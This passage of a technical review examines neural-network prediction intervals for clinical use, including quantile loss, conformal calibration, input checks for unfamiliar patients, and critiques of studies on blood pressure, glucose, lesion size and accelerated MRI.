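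Many outcomes arrive months after the prediction. The hospital should group them by prediction date and wait until follow-up is nearly complete, because patients who return early may be sicker than those who return late. If the model predicts blood pressure in one year, a fault could go undetected for more than a year. Meanwhile, staff can track inputs and interval widths, which are available immediately. A sudden change in either is a reason to measure some outcomes sooner. But stable inputs are weak evidence of stable coverage, because the blood pressure monitors in the example could go wrong without changing any input.

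Recalibration is enough when the interval's bounds are off by similar amounts for all patients. If those amounts depend strongly on patients' characteristics, or if wider intervals no longer correspond to larger prediction errors, the network probably needs retraining.

### Narrow intervals for unfamiliar patients

The quantile loss does not train a network to widen its intervals for unfamiliar patients, and the intervals can even become narrower. Suppose the youngest patients in the training data are 40, and the network's 90% intervals average 30 mmHg wide at that age and 50 mmHg wide at age 80. If the network continues this trend in a straight line, a patient aged 20 will get an interval only 20 mmHg wide.

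Conformal calibration does not solve this problem, because it uses familiar patients to set the size of the correction. Alaa and colleagues note that coverage is likely to fail for patients with few similar training examples, which is also where clinicians most need to know how uncertain a prediction is. Monitoring is also unlikely to reveal the failure quickly, because these patients are rare.

The software should therefore check the inputs before it displays an interval. Checking that each value lies within the range of the training data is easy, but it misses unusual combinations, such as a very low body weight in a very tall adult. Measuring the distance to the most similar training patients can detect some of these combinations. If the software withholds the interval whenever this distance exceeds the 99th percentile among held-out patients, it will withhold about 1% of intervals for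 patients like those in the training data, a small loss in exchange for catching some patients who are unlike them.

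## Intervals for blood pressure, glucose and other clinical measurements

Researchers have rarely tested neural networks trained with the quantile loss on clinical measurements, so much of the evidence comes from other models trained with the same loss and from networks that produce intervals in another way. In some of these studies, the intervals achieved coverage at or near the target but were too wide to guide a decision about one patient.

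### Blood pressure from a wrist sensor

Cuff monitors measure blood pressure only intermittently and can be uncomfortable. Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, instead estimated pressure from a wrist device that recorded the heart's electrical activity and, with a light sensor, the pulse. During their normal activities, the 483 participants also wore a cuff monitor that took a reference reading every half hour by day and every hour at night.

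Their model was not a neural network. It used boosted decision trees, trained with the quantile loss at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, followed by conformal calibration on people kept out of training. Its seven inputs included heart rate and the delay between a heartbeat and the arrival of the pulse at the wrist. In each of five random divisions, 60% of the people went into training, 24% into calibration and 16% into testing. The results were:

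| Pressure | Coverage, 90% target | Correction at each end | Coverage, 95% target | Correction at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic, day | 89.1% | 1.4 mmHg | 94.7% | 8.4 mmHg |
| Systolic, night | 91.7% | 4.3 mmHg | 96.6% | 10.2 mmHg |
| Diastolic, day | 90.6% | 1.2 mmHg | 95.6% | 5.9 mmHg |
| Diastolic, night | 91.7% | 3.3 mmHg | 95.5% | 7.3 mmHg |

Every correction is positive, so the trees' uncorrected intervals were too narrow. The corrections are larger for the 95% target because those intervals apparently started from the same 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles as the 90% intervals.

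Coverage was within two points of the target in every case. Each test set contained only about 77 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues also filled gaps in the recordings by repeating earlier data, so the test sets contained less information than their size suggests.

They do not report how many readings fell above the interval and how many fell below it. The median prediction for systolic pressure was on average 3.1 mmHg too low by day and 2.8 mmHg too high at night. If both ends of a 90% interval were also 3.1 mmHg too low by day, about 7% of daytime readings would fall above the interval and 3% below it. The interval would then miss high readings, which matter most for detecting hypertension, more often than low ones.

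Shen and colleagues call their ranges confidence intervals, but they are prediction intervals.

### When a valid interval is too wide to use

The paper gives the corrections but not the widths of the intervals, which can be estimated roughly from the prediction errors. For systolic pressure over 24 hours, the mean absolute error was 14.3 mmHg and the standard deviation of the errors was 17.95 mmHg. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval is about 2 × 1.645 × 17.95 = 59 mmHg wide. An estimate of 125 mmHg would then have an interval from about 95 to 155 mmHg, which includes both healthy pressure and hypertension.

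The reported corrections are consistent with this estimate. During the day, the 95% intervals were 14 mmHg wider than the 90% intervals, compared with about 11 mmHg if the errors were normally distributed. Each extra percentage point of coverage therefore added about 2.5 mmHg to the width.

The cuff readings had a standard deviation of 20.0 mmHg, so a single 90% interval used for every patient would be about 66 mmHg wide. The intervals from the sensor and model were only about 10% narrower. The correlation between estimated and actual pressure was also weak, ranging from 0.30 to 0.43 for systolic and diastolic pressure by day and night.

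Conformal calibration makes an interval wide enough for the model's errors, but it cannot reduce them. A model can therefore reach the coverage in the table and still be of little use to a clinician. In one of the paper's plots, the point prediction is below 140 mmHg but the interval includes hypertensive readings. An interval 59 mmHg wide would include 140 for any estimate between about 111 and 169, so it would also include hypertensive readings for many people with healthy pressure.

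Narrower intervals require better predictions. Shen and colleagues cite the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's standard for blood pressure devices, which allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. A device with an error standard deviation of 8 mmHg would have a 90% interval about 26 mmHg wide. Shen and colleagues left out age, sex and body mass index. They cite another boosted model, tested on the same collection of recordings, that included demographic characteristics and had an error standard deviation of 14.5 mmHg. By the same calculation, its 90% interval would be about 48 mmHg wide, which is better than theirs but still far from the standard.

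Kong's forecasts of lesion size on CT scans have the same problem. The networks, none of which used the quantile loss, predicted the logarithm of the ratio of a lesion's volume at its fifth scan to its volume at the fourth. After conformal calibration, the 95% intervals from an ensemble of five networks contained all 38 test lesions, but their average width was 2.79 on the logarithmic scale. An interval of that width centred on no change runs from a quarter of the lesion's current volume to four times that volume.

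For a lesion that keeps its shape, this corresponds to anything from a 37% decrease in diameter to a 59% increase. Under RECIST, the usual criteria for tumour response, a 30% decrease in the total diameter of the measured lesions counts as a partial response and a 20% increase as progression, so the interval includes both outcomes. The widest intervals, from a network with dropout, had an average width of 3.28, which makes the upper bound about 27 times the lower one.

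Calibration made the ensemble's intervals 21% wider even though they already covered 99.7% of the test lesions, averaged over ten training runs. The correction came from the largest error among only 19 calibration patients, so a single unusual patient could widen every patient's interval.

The test lesions may also have been unusually easy to predict. The ensemble's root mean squared error on them was 0.43, which corresponds to a 95% interval about 1.7 wide if errors are normally distributed. A similar network had an error of 0.64 in cross-validation on the development patients, which corresponds to a width of about 2.5. More calibration patients would make the correction more stable, but the intervals would probably remain wide. Extending a straight line through each lesion's earlier measurements gave an error of 0.42, slightly lower than the best network's.

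### Forecasting glucose

A person with type 1 diabetes can prevent a dangerous fall in blood glucose by eating or adjusting insulin, if a warning comes early enough. Tan and McBeth forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead for their 25 patients, using the previous three hours of glucose, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and one further input such as heart rate. They tested three kinds of neural network for sequences: LSTM, GRU and Transformer. They did not test the quantile loss, but compared three other ways to measure uncertainty:

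- **Monte Carlo dropout** leaves dropout switched on and repeats the prediction many times. The interval comes from the spread of the repeated predictions.
- **Evidential regression** gives the network four outputs for each forecast: a mean and three numbers, a, b and v, that determine the spread of a t-distribution. The aleatoric variance is b/(a − 1), the epistemic variance is b/((a − 1)v), and their sum determines the interval.
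- **Bayesian ridge regression** is a linear model whose normal distribution accounts for both residual noise and uncertainty in the coefficients.

For the Transformer with heart rate as an input, and for the linear model with the same inputs, the results at 60 minutes were:

| Method | Calibration error, in points | Correlation of uncertainty with error | Correlation of uncertainty with risk zone | Low glucose detected |
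|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 19 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 72% |
| Evidential regression | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 89% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 88% |

Evidential regression was the best calibrated method for all three kinds of network, with calibration errors of about 5 points or less for 30-minute forecasts and 2 or less for 60-minute forecasts. The error for the Transformer with dropout roughly doubled, from 9 points at 30 minutes to 19 at 60, although the paper describes calibration error as independent of the forecast horizon.

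The dropout intervals were too narrow, probably because they left out aleatoric uncertainty. Tan and McBeth trained the dropout networks on squared error and based the intervals only on the variation between repeated predictions. Kong added a predicted variance to this variation, and the intervals were too wide instead. Dropout's poor result is therefore partly due to how Tan and McBeth implemented it.

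The risk zones come from the Diabetes Technology Society error grid, in which clinicians classified pairs of predicted and actual glucose values from A (no risk) to E (extreme risk). A forecast in a dangerous zone could lead a patient to take the wrong action, so its interval should ideally be wide. The evidential Transformer's uncertainty had a correlation with risk zone of 0.21 at 30 minutes and 0.34 at 60, roughly two-thirds of the maximum possible in both cases. The maximum is low because about 97% of the 30-minute forecasts and 89% of the 60-minute forecasts were tied in zone A. Even an uncertainty measure that ranked every forecast outside zone A above every forecast inside it would have a correlation of only about 0.3 at 30 minutes and 0.54 at 60.

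The linear model tracked the risk zones almost as well as the best network, even though its intervals were too wide. It also detected low glucose similarly well, but the network balanced missed episodes and false alarms better. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes this balance and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.85 for the evidential Transformer and 0.74 for the linear model.

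Tan and McBeth do not give average interval widths. The evidential Transformer's 60-minute forecasts differed from the actual glucose by 8.1% on average. If errors are normal and proportional to the glucose level, a 90% interval would extend about 17% either side of the forecast, for example from 83 to 117 mg/dL around a forecast of 100. Low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) would then be unlikely at a forecast of 100, but not at 80. These intervals come closest of those considered here to being useful for individual decisions, but the evidence comes from only 25 people, and their earlier readings were in the training data.

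### Forecasting vital signs in intensive care

In *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) predicted measurements such as heart rate and arterial pressure for intensive care patients. One data set had readings every minute from 121 patients, and the other had hourly readings from 2,485. The networks forecast the next three minutes or three hours, with 95% intervals.

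One method uses a second network to reconstruct a patient's inputs from the prediction network's internal features. A large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The method turns these errors into intervals in two ways. The first finds validation cases with similar reconstruction errors and uses a high quantile of their prediction errors as the margin. The second fits a joint distribution, a Gaussian copula, to the reconstruction and prediction errors.

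Both versions scored better overall than six conformal baselines on the minute-level data. On the hourly data, which had only 1,244 validation cases, the copula version scored best and the version based on similar cases had poorer coverage.

The clinical value of these intervals is hard to judge. The paper shows its results in colour maps that rescale each measure from the best method to the worst, and does not report the actual coverage or the widths in clinical units. The overall score also weights coverage very heavily. It adds the average width, as a fraction of the outcome's range, to 1,000 times the squared coverage error and a smaller term for the size of the misses. This formula penalises 92% coverage almost as much as widening every interval by the outcome's entire range. A method could therefore get the best score with intervals that no clinician would find informative.

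Wang and colleagues criticize quantile regression for having no coverage guarantee and for tending to perform poorly on unfamiliar data. Conformal calibration addresses the lack of a guarantee. Their experiments did not include quantile regression, so the results do not show which approach is better.

### Estimating the share of cancer cells

DeepDeconUQ is one of the few neural networks that clinical researchers have trained with the quantile loss and then corrected by conformal calibration. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDeconUQ estimates malignant cell fraction prediction intervals in bulk RNA-seq tissue*, designed it to estimate the fraction of cancerous cells in a tissue sample from the combined gene activity of all the cells. This fraction can affect diagnosis and treatment.

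Real samples with known fractions are scarce, so they simulated tissue by mixing measurements of individual cancerous and normal cells. For leukaemia they made 30,000 mixtures from the cells of 15 patients. They used 70% of the mixtures to train the network and 30% to calibrate it, then tested the intervals on real samples. They also tested MEAD, an existing statistical method. For 90% intervals, with widths in percentage points of the cell fraction, the results were:

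| Real samples | DeepDeconUQ coverage | DeepDeconUQ width | MEAD coverage | MEAD width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, primary | 87.6% | 57 | 70.5% | 63 |
| Leukaemia, recurrent | 85.3% | 60 | 70.6% | 59 |
| Leukaemia, BeatAML study | 73.0% | 55 | 54.4% | 43 |
| Neuroblastoma | 46.0% | 29 | 39.7% | 22 |
| Head and neck cancer | 43.3% | 10 | 27.0% | 6 |

The network had higher coverage than MEAD on all five sets. MEAD's intervals were narrower on four of the five, although Huang and colleagues write that the network's were the narrowest. A third method, RNA-Sieve, gave an interval from 0% to 100% for every real sample. Huang and colleagues rank it last because these intervals, despite their perfect coverage, contained no information.

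DeepDeconUQ's intervals were often not very useful either. On primary leukaemia, coverage was nearly right, but a typical interval for the fraction of cancer cells might run from 20% to 77%. On head and neck cancer, the intervals were narrow but missed the actual fraction more than half the time. This failure is more dangerous, because a clinician has no reason to distrust a narrow interval.

Huang and colleagues attribute some undercoverage to errors in the reference measurements, but such errors seem unlikely to explain a fall in coverage from 90% to 43%. A more likely cause is that simulated and real tissue are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee does not extend to real samples. In simulations, an uncalibrated version of the network had wider intervals that covered too many samples. Calibration on simulated tissue therefore seems to have narrowed the intervals when real tissue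 required wider ones.

Dividing the mixtures at random may have added to the problem, since mixtures of the same patient's cells could be in both the training and calibration sets. Calibrating on even a modest number of real samples would probably be more informative than calibrating on thousands more simulated ones.

### Outcomes outside the interval as a warning

A prediction interval can also show the range of normal outcomes, so an outcome outside it signals that something has changed. *A Deep Learning Framework for Automatic Meal Detection and Estimation* (Daniels, Herrero and Georgiou, 2022) applies this idea to an artificial pancreas, a system that adjusts insulin automatically. Users normally have to tell the system about each meal, and they sometimes forget.

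One LSTM network used the quantile loss at 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 to estimate the last 20 minutes of glucose from earlier glucose readings, insulin and announced meals. Glucose that stayed above the 95% interval suggested a meal that the user had not announced. Even with correct intervals, 2.5% of readings would lie above the upper boundary by chance, which is about seven a day if readings are taken every five minutes. To detect a meal, the system therefore required at least three readings above the boundary and a glucose rise of at least 1 mg/dL per minute.

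In two months of simulation with ten virtual adults, the system detected 76% of all meals and snacks, after an average of 38 minutes, and 93% of its alarms were correct. It detected 92% of full meals but only 24% of snacks, because a small snack barely moves glucose outside the interval. Meal detection raised the time glucose spent in the target range from 73.9% to 77.8%, compared with 84.7% when simulated users announced their meals, with realistic mistakes in the announcements. Real patients also exercise, fall ill and wear faulty sensors, any of which could push glucose readings outside the interval without a meal.

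Researchers used a similar approach for brain scans before neural networks with intervals became common in this field. Palma, Tavakoli and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying uncertainty in brain-predicted age using scalar-on-image quantile regression*, predicted people's age from MRI scans with linear quantile regression. They fitted the model to 229 cognitively normal older people and then applied it to people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. If someone's actual age is below the interval, the brain looks older than expected. The results for 90% intervals were:

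| Group | People | Age inside the interval | Age below it | Age above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 229 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 387 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 180 | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The interval describes healthy people, so its low coverage in the two patient groups is not a fault. The relevant figure for calibration is the 86% coverage among cognitively normal people, whose predictions came from cross-validation. The shortfall was entirely at the upper end of the interval. Some undercoverage is unsurprising, because the model had 54 inputs per scan and only about 206 training cases in each round. The formula of Bai and colleagues gives about 66% coverage for an unpenalized linear model of this size, so the model's penalty on large coefficients probably prevented a much larger shortfall.

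The interval would not work as a diagnostic test by itself, because only 28% of people with Alzheimer's disease had an age below it. It was also wide, since the root mean squared error of 4.4 years in the cognitively normal group implies a 90% interval of about 15 years if errors are normal. Palma and colleagues found some evidence that people whose age was below the interval had worse cognitive scores than the rest, so it may still be informative about decline.

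### How quantile methods compared with alternatives

None of these studies directly compared a quantile-loss network with another interval method built on the same network. Where less direct comparisons are possible, quantile methods sometimes did worse:

- **Blood pressure.** The quantile-trained trees of Shen and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 14.3 mmHg, compared with 11.4 for the boosted model that included demographic characteristics. A neural network that they cite reached 6.1 mmHg, but its data included clinic readings, which are easier to predict.
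- **Cancer cells.** MEAD usually gave narrower intervals than DeepDeconUQ, although its coverage was lower on all five sets of real samples. The paper does not report an interval score that would weigh one against the other.
- **Meal detection.** Daniels and colleagues report an F-score, which combines the accuracy of alarms with the share of meals detected, of 0.84 with snacks included. A method that simulates glucose directly reached 0.91 and detected meals 12 minutes sooner. On full meals alone, the quantile network scored 0.92. The two methods faced different simulated patients and meals, so the difference may not be due to the quantile loss.

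The table below compares the studies that used real patient data. Widths marked "estimated" are calculated from prediction errors, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Study and outcome | Model | Quantile loss | Target | Coverage | Typical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, systolic pressure | Boosted trees | Yes | 90% | 89.1% by day, 91.7% at night | 59 mmHg (estimated) |
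| Tan and McBeth, glucose in 60 minutes | Neural network, evidential | No | Several levels | Within 1 point on average | 17% either side of the forecast, for a 90% interval (estimated) |
| Wang and colleagues, vital signs | Neural network | No | 95% | Only relative scores | Only relative scores |
| Kong, lesion volume | Neural network ensemble | No | 95% | 100% of 38 lesions | From a quarter of the current volume to four times it |
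| Huang and colleagues, cancer cell fraction | Neural network | Yes | 90% | 43% to 88% | 10 to 60 percentage points |
| Palma and colleagues, age from brain scans | Linear regression | Yes | 90% | 86% of cognitively normal people | 15 years (estimated) |

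## Intervals for every pixel of a medical image

MRI scans are slow because the scanner takes its measurements one after another. Accelerated MRI takes only some of them, and a neural network estimates the image that a full scan would have produced. This estimate can look sharp and still contain structures that do not exist in the patient, which researchers call hallucinations. Prediction intervals can show a radiologist where the image is unreliable. The network predicts an interval for the brightness of every pixel, so a slice of 320 by 320 pixels needs 102,400 intervals.

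### Building and calibrating the intervals

In *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output a point prediction, a lower quantile and an upper quantile for each pixel. Training averages the quantile loss over all pixels, with τ = α/2 for the lower quantile and τ = 1 − α/2 for the upper one.

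The raw intervals may contain too few of the true values, so a calibration step multiplies them by a number λ. If f is a pixel's predicted brightness, and d₁ and d₂ are its distances from the lower and upper quantiles, the corrected interval is:

f − λd₁ to f + λd₂

Suppose a pixel has a predicted brightness of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and quantiles of 0.44 and 0.58. With λ = 1.5, its interval becomes 0.41 to 0.62. Multiplying by λ suits images better than adding a constant, because a constant would widen the intervals in the black background as much as those in the knee.

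The developer finds λ with n held-out images:

1. Start with a λ large enough for the intervals to contain nearly every true value.
2. For each image, calculate the share of pixels whose true brightness lies outside the interval.
3. Average these shares over the images and add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
4. Lower λ in small steps until the total exceeds α, then go back one step.

The margin allows for an unlucky set of calibration images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average share of pixels outside their intervals stays at or below α for new images from the same population. This is stronger than the guarantee of ordinary conformal calibration, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

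The loop in the paper's pseudocode never runs, because the miss rate starts at 1 and the loop continues only while the rate is at most α. Changing the starting value to 0 fixes this.

The margin depends on the number of images, not pixels, because errors within an image are related. With α = δ = 0.1 and the 3,474 knee slices that Angelopoulos and colleagues used for calibration, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so at most 8.2% of calibration pixels may lie outside their intervals. With fewer than 116 images, the margin exceeds 10% and no λ is acceptable. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues used formulas that give a smaller margin. As with repeated readings, all slices from one patient should go into the same set.

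### Four ways to estimate the widths

Calibration works with any initial estimate of uncertainty, but a poor one needs wider intervals to meet the same limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared four:

- **Size of the error.** A second output predicts the absolute error of the point prediction, which gives a symmetric interval.
- **Normal distribution.** The network predicts a mean and a variance for each pixel, which also gives a symmetric interval.
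- **Brightness categories.** The network predicts a probability for each of 50 brightness levels. This takes a lot of memory, and the interval can only change in steps.
- **Quantile regression.** The network predicts the two boundaries directly, so the interval can extend further on one side.

They tested all four methods on microscope images of white blood cells and on knee MRI at fourfold acceleration, which uses a quarter of the usual measurements. Every method met the 10% limit, and quantile regression had the narrowest intervals on both tasks. Its miss rates were also the most even across four groups of pixels sorted by interval width. The categories method looked even on the knee images too, but only because nearly all its intervals had the same width.

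Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend quantile regression because of these results and its asymmetric intervals. Their comparison with the normal distribution is less convincing, because they tried only two learning rates and the network that used the normal distribution failed to train properly on the cell images.

### Accelerated scans of the brain and knee

In January 2026, researchers reported a more detailed test on fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data. One network reconstructed each image, and a second used the reconstruction to predict quantiles. They tested this on brain scans at accelerations from twofold to tenfold and on knee scans at fourfold and sixfold. For comparison, they trained another network to predict the size of the error.

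At fourfold acceleration, the correlations between interval width and true error were:

| Scan | Quantile regression | Predicted size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Knee | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The researchers blurred both maps slightly before calculating these figures. Without blurring, the brain correlation for quantile regression fell to 0.39. Even correct interval widths would not match the error at every pixel, but the drop means the maps are good at finding unreliable regions but not individual pixels.

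A high correlation is also not evidence of calibration, because multiplying every width by λ leaves the correlation unchanged. Calibration only sets λ, so the size of the calibration set cannot explain the correlation of 0.24. The researchers attribute it to the small knee calibration set, which had 50 scans compared with 689 for the brain, but the cause is more likely to be how the network was trained.

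For brain scans, λ rose from 1.31 at twofold acceleration to 1.59 at sixfold and 1.87 at tenfold, so the raw intervals became increasingly too narrow as the scanner collected less data. If a hospital used the twofold value for tenfold scans, its intervals would be 30% narrower than they should be. The number of calibration scans had much less effect on λ, which at sixfold acceleration was 1.63 with half of the scans and 1.58 with a quarter.

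The intended coverage of these intervals is not entirely clear. The paper sets "α = 90%", but in its formulas α is the share of pixels allowed to fall outside their intervals. With α = 0.9, the network would have learned the 0.45 and 0.55 quantiles, and only 10% of pixels would need to lie inside their intervals. Such intervals would be useless, so the researchers probably meant 90% coverage, or α = 0.1. Coverage on the test images would show which was intended, but the results include only correlations and average widths. The values of λ don't help, because λ can exceed 1 under either reading.

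In several abnormal brains, the intervals were widest around the lesions. They also widened around an artificial bright lesion that the researchers added to test images, but stayed narrow around a torn meniscus in one knee, where the reconstruction was accurate. A wide interval therefore indicates an unreliable reconstruction rather than disease.

The researchers also tested the interval widths as a guide to how much a scan can be accelerated. Earlier work had found fourfold acceleration clinically reliable, so they took the greatest width at that acceleration as the limit. The widths for a healthy brain stayed below this limit even at tenfold acceleration, while those for two of three abnormal brains exceeded it at sixfold. A scanner could in principle start with a fast scan and collect more data only when the widths are too large. However, these are a few selected examples, and the intervals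 are unreliable if the reconstruction network makes a mistake that can't be detected from its output.

### Calibrating the quantile levels

A single λ widens every interval in the same proportion. *QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the correction vary across the image. Its network takes τ as an input, as in simultaneous quantile regression, so it can predict any quantile of every pixel. Calibration then adjusts the quantile levels of the two bounds instead of the interval widths. It finds the highest level for the lower bound and the lowest level for the upper bound that each leave at most about α/2 of the calibration pixels outside. Moving the upper bound from the 0.95 to the 0.97 quantile might barely change it for a pixel in the background but raise it a lot for one at the edge of a bone.

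For MRI, the calibrated levels were 0.038 and 0.957, close to the 0.05 and 0.95 that a perfect network would need. On one set of microscope images, the lower level was 0.22, so the network's predicted 0.22 quantile was really at about 0.05. On images with simulated Poisson noise, where brighter pixels are noisier, the levels were 0.0000005 and 0.9999995. Training draws τ at random and would almost never have drawn levels that extreme, so the boundaries there are extrapolations.

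The gain for MRI was very small. With all methods calibrated to the same 10% limit, the average widths on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Quantile network with one λ | 0.1096 |
| Quantile network with a separate λ for two groups of pixels | 0.1084 |
| QUTCC | 0.1083 |
| QUTCC's network with one λ | 0.1071 |
| Ten networks that each predict a mean and variance | 0.1055 |

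QUTCC's intervals were about 1% narrower than those of the standard method. This advantage grew with acceleration, from 0.5% at fourfold to 2.8% at sixteenfold. QUTCC's network did slightly better with a single λ, so calibrating the levels did not help here. The ensemble had the narrowest intervals but took ten times as long to train.

On the images with Poisson noise, QUTCC's intervals were 15% narrower than those from the single λ. Part of this came from lower coverage, since 9.3% of test pixels lay outside QUTCC's intervals, compared with 4.9% for the single λ. For MRI, the simpler method seems good enough.

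Ye and colleagues also show reconstructions that contain a structure not in the true image. Both QUTCC and the single λ gave wide intervals there. This is encouraging, but the examples do not show how often a hallucination has narrow intervals, which is the more dangerous case.

### Finding lesions and drawing their boundaries

Quantile intervals can also help to find lesions if the network learns what a healthy brain looks like. In *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection*, Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on brain scans with few lesions. The network therefore tends to reconstruct a healthy version of any scan it receives. It outputs the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of each pixel, and any pixel whose value falls outside this range counts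 as a possible lesion.

Even a perfect interval of this kind flags 5% of healthy pixels, which would be about 205 pixels per slice in the study's 64 by 64 images. A second version therefore predicts the 0.15 and 0.5 quantiles, converts them to a mean and standard deviation by assuming a normal distribution, and calculates a p-value for each pixel. It then applies a standard correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged pixels.

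Akrami and colleagues tested both versions on 28 stroke patients. They measured overlap with the lesions that experts had outlined using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

| Method | Without conformal calibration | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels outside the 95% interval | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| P-values from two quantiles | 0.37 | 0.41 |
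| Autoencoder that predicts a mean and variance | 0.006 | not tested |

The last method failed because its predicted variances were far too small, so it flagged most of the brain. When an autoencoder reconstructs its training images almost perfectly, it can keep improving its likelihood by shrinking the variance towards zero. The quantile loss cannot be improved without limit in this way. But this method was easy to beat, since most autoencoders avoid the problem by fixing the variance. A Dice coefficient of 0.41 is also too low for outlining a lesion without an expert. The calibration patients came from studies of head injury, so the coverage guarantee does not extend to the stroke patients.

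#### Uncertain boundaries

Radiologists often disagree about where a lesion ends. Akrami and colleagues tried to predict this disagreement in CT scans of the lung, using nodule outlines drawn by four radiologists. Each pixel's label y is 1 if a radiologist marked the pixel as part of a nodule and 0 otherwise. An ordinary interval would be uninformative for a yes-or-no outcome like y, so the network draws several regions instead.

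For a threshold p, including a pixel in the region adds y − p to the score, and leaving it out adds nothing. With p = 0.125, including a marked pixel adds 0.875 and including an unmarked one subtracts 0.125, so including a pixel raises the expected score if the chance that a radiologist would mark it is above 12.5%. In general, the best region contains the pixels whose chance of being marked is above p. These are the pixels where the quantile of y at τ = 1 − p equals 1. Training uses a smooth version of this choice. The paper calls the formula a loss, but code has to maximize it or minimize its negative.

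The thresholds 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 correspond to agreement by at least one, two, three and all four radiologists. They should produce four nested regions. The boundary is more uncertain where the edges of these regions are farther apart.

An ordinary segmentation network can produce the same regions by applying the four thresholds to its predicted probabilities. The Dice coefficients were almost the same:

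| Region marked by | Quantile network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| At least two | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| At least three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.27 | 0.32 |

In 64% of the test images, the four radiologists did not all agree on any pixel. The last row excludes these images, and both networks did poorly on the rest. Since the quantile version was not significantly better, thresholding ordinary probabilities is the simpler choice.

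### How a whole lesion can fall outside

A limit of 10% allows 10,240 pixels of a 320 by 320 image to lie outside their intervals. A lesion 20 pixels across, or 10 mm if each pixel is half a millimetre wide, contains about 314 pixels, or 0.3% of the image. Every pixel in the lesion could lie outside its interval while the image stayed far below the limit. A single image can also exceed the limit, because the limit applies to the average over images.

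Easy pixels can raise an image's overall coverage enough to hide poor coverage elsewhere. Suppose 60% of the pixels in a knee image are background, and 99% of those lie inside their intervals. Overall coverage is then 90% even if coverage in the knee is only 76.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an extreme case in which very narrow intervals of one fixed width cover the easiest 90% of pixels and miss all the others.

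Their check of miss rates by interval width would expose that case, but not wrongly narrow intervals confined to a small lesion. The lesion's 314 pixels would be among the 25,600 in the narrowest quarter and would raise the miss rate there by at most 1.2 percentage points. A more direct check is to collect images with outlined lesions and calculate coverage inside the outlines. The sample size is then the number of patients with lesions, not the number of pixels. If coverage is poor, the developer can calibrate a separate λ on lesion pixels, although the software would need to identify where to apply it in a new image.

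Even correct intervals for every pixel do not show how the errors combine. Suppose each pixel in the lesion has a 90% interval of 10 units either side of the prediction. The interval for the lesion's average brightness is only about 0.6 units either side if the errors are independent and roughly normal, but 10 units if they all go up and down together. The pixel intervals are the same in both cases, so a clinician cannot use them to work out the uncertainty of a lesion's brightness or volume.

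In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that pixel maps don't account for structure. They propose judging uncertainty by apparent changes in anatomy.

### Intervals for a clinical measurement

Another approach puts the interval around the quantity the clinician will use. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this for a classifier that detects meniscus tears in accelerated knee scans. The interval is meant to contain the score the classifier would have given the fully sampled image, and the scan stops once the interval is narrow enough. The interval measures only the uncertainty due to acceleration, so it can be narrow even if the classifier would miss the tear on a fully sampled image.

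*CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) puts intervals around the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap and the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. For each knee scan, one network generates 20 plausible reconstructions, and a second outlines the cartilage in each. The margin on each side of the average volume is the standard deviation of the 20 volumes multiplied by a factor from conformal calibration. For the heart, the method combines 20 reconstructions of the full ventricle with 20 of the contracted one. It does not use the quantile loss for either measurement.

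They simulated scans that begin at 32-fold acceleration and collect more data until the interval is narrower than 0.5 cm³ for cartilage or 15 percentage points for ejection fraction. The results at the point of stopping, for 90% intervals, were:

| Measurement | Calibrated | Coverage | Average error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartilage volume | No | 17.6% | 0.91 cm³ | 32 |
| Cartilage volume | Yes | 61.1% | 0.42 cm³ | 4.35 |
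| Ejection fraction | No | 20.0% | 16.5 points | 13.2 |
| Ejection fraction | Yes | 85.7% | 5.9 points | 8.3 |

Without calibration, the scans stopped much too early. Calibration helped a great deal, but coverage was still below 90%, especially for cartilage. The heart data had only five calibration patients. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine, and with five, even the largest score guarantees only 83% coverage.

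The knee data had ten calibration patients, which is just enough. If these and the test patients were exchangeable, coverage as low as 61% at a fixed acceleration would occur only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fischer and colleagues suspect a difference between the calibration and test patients. The stopping rule may also contribute, because it stops when an interval is narrow, and some intervals are too narrow.

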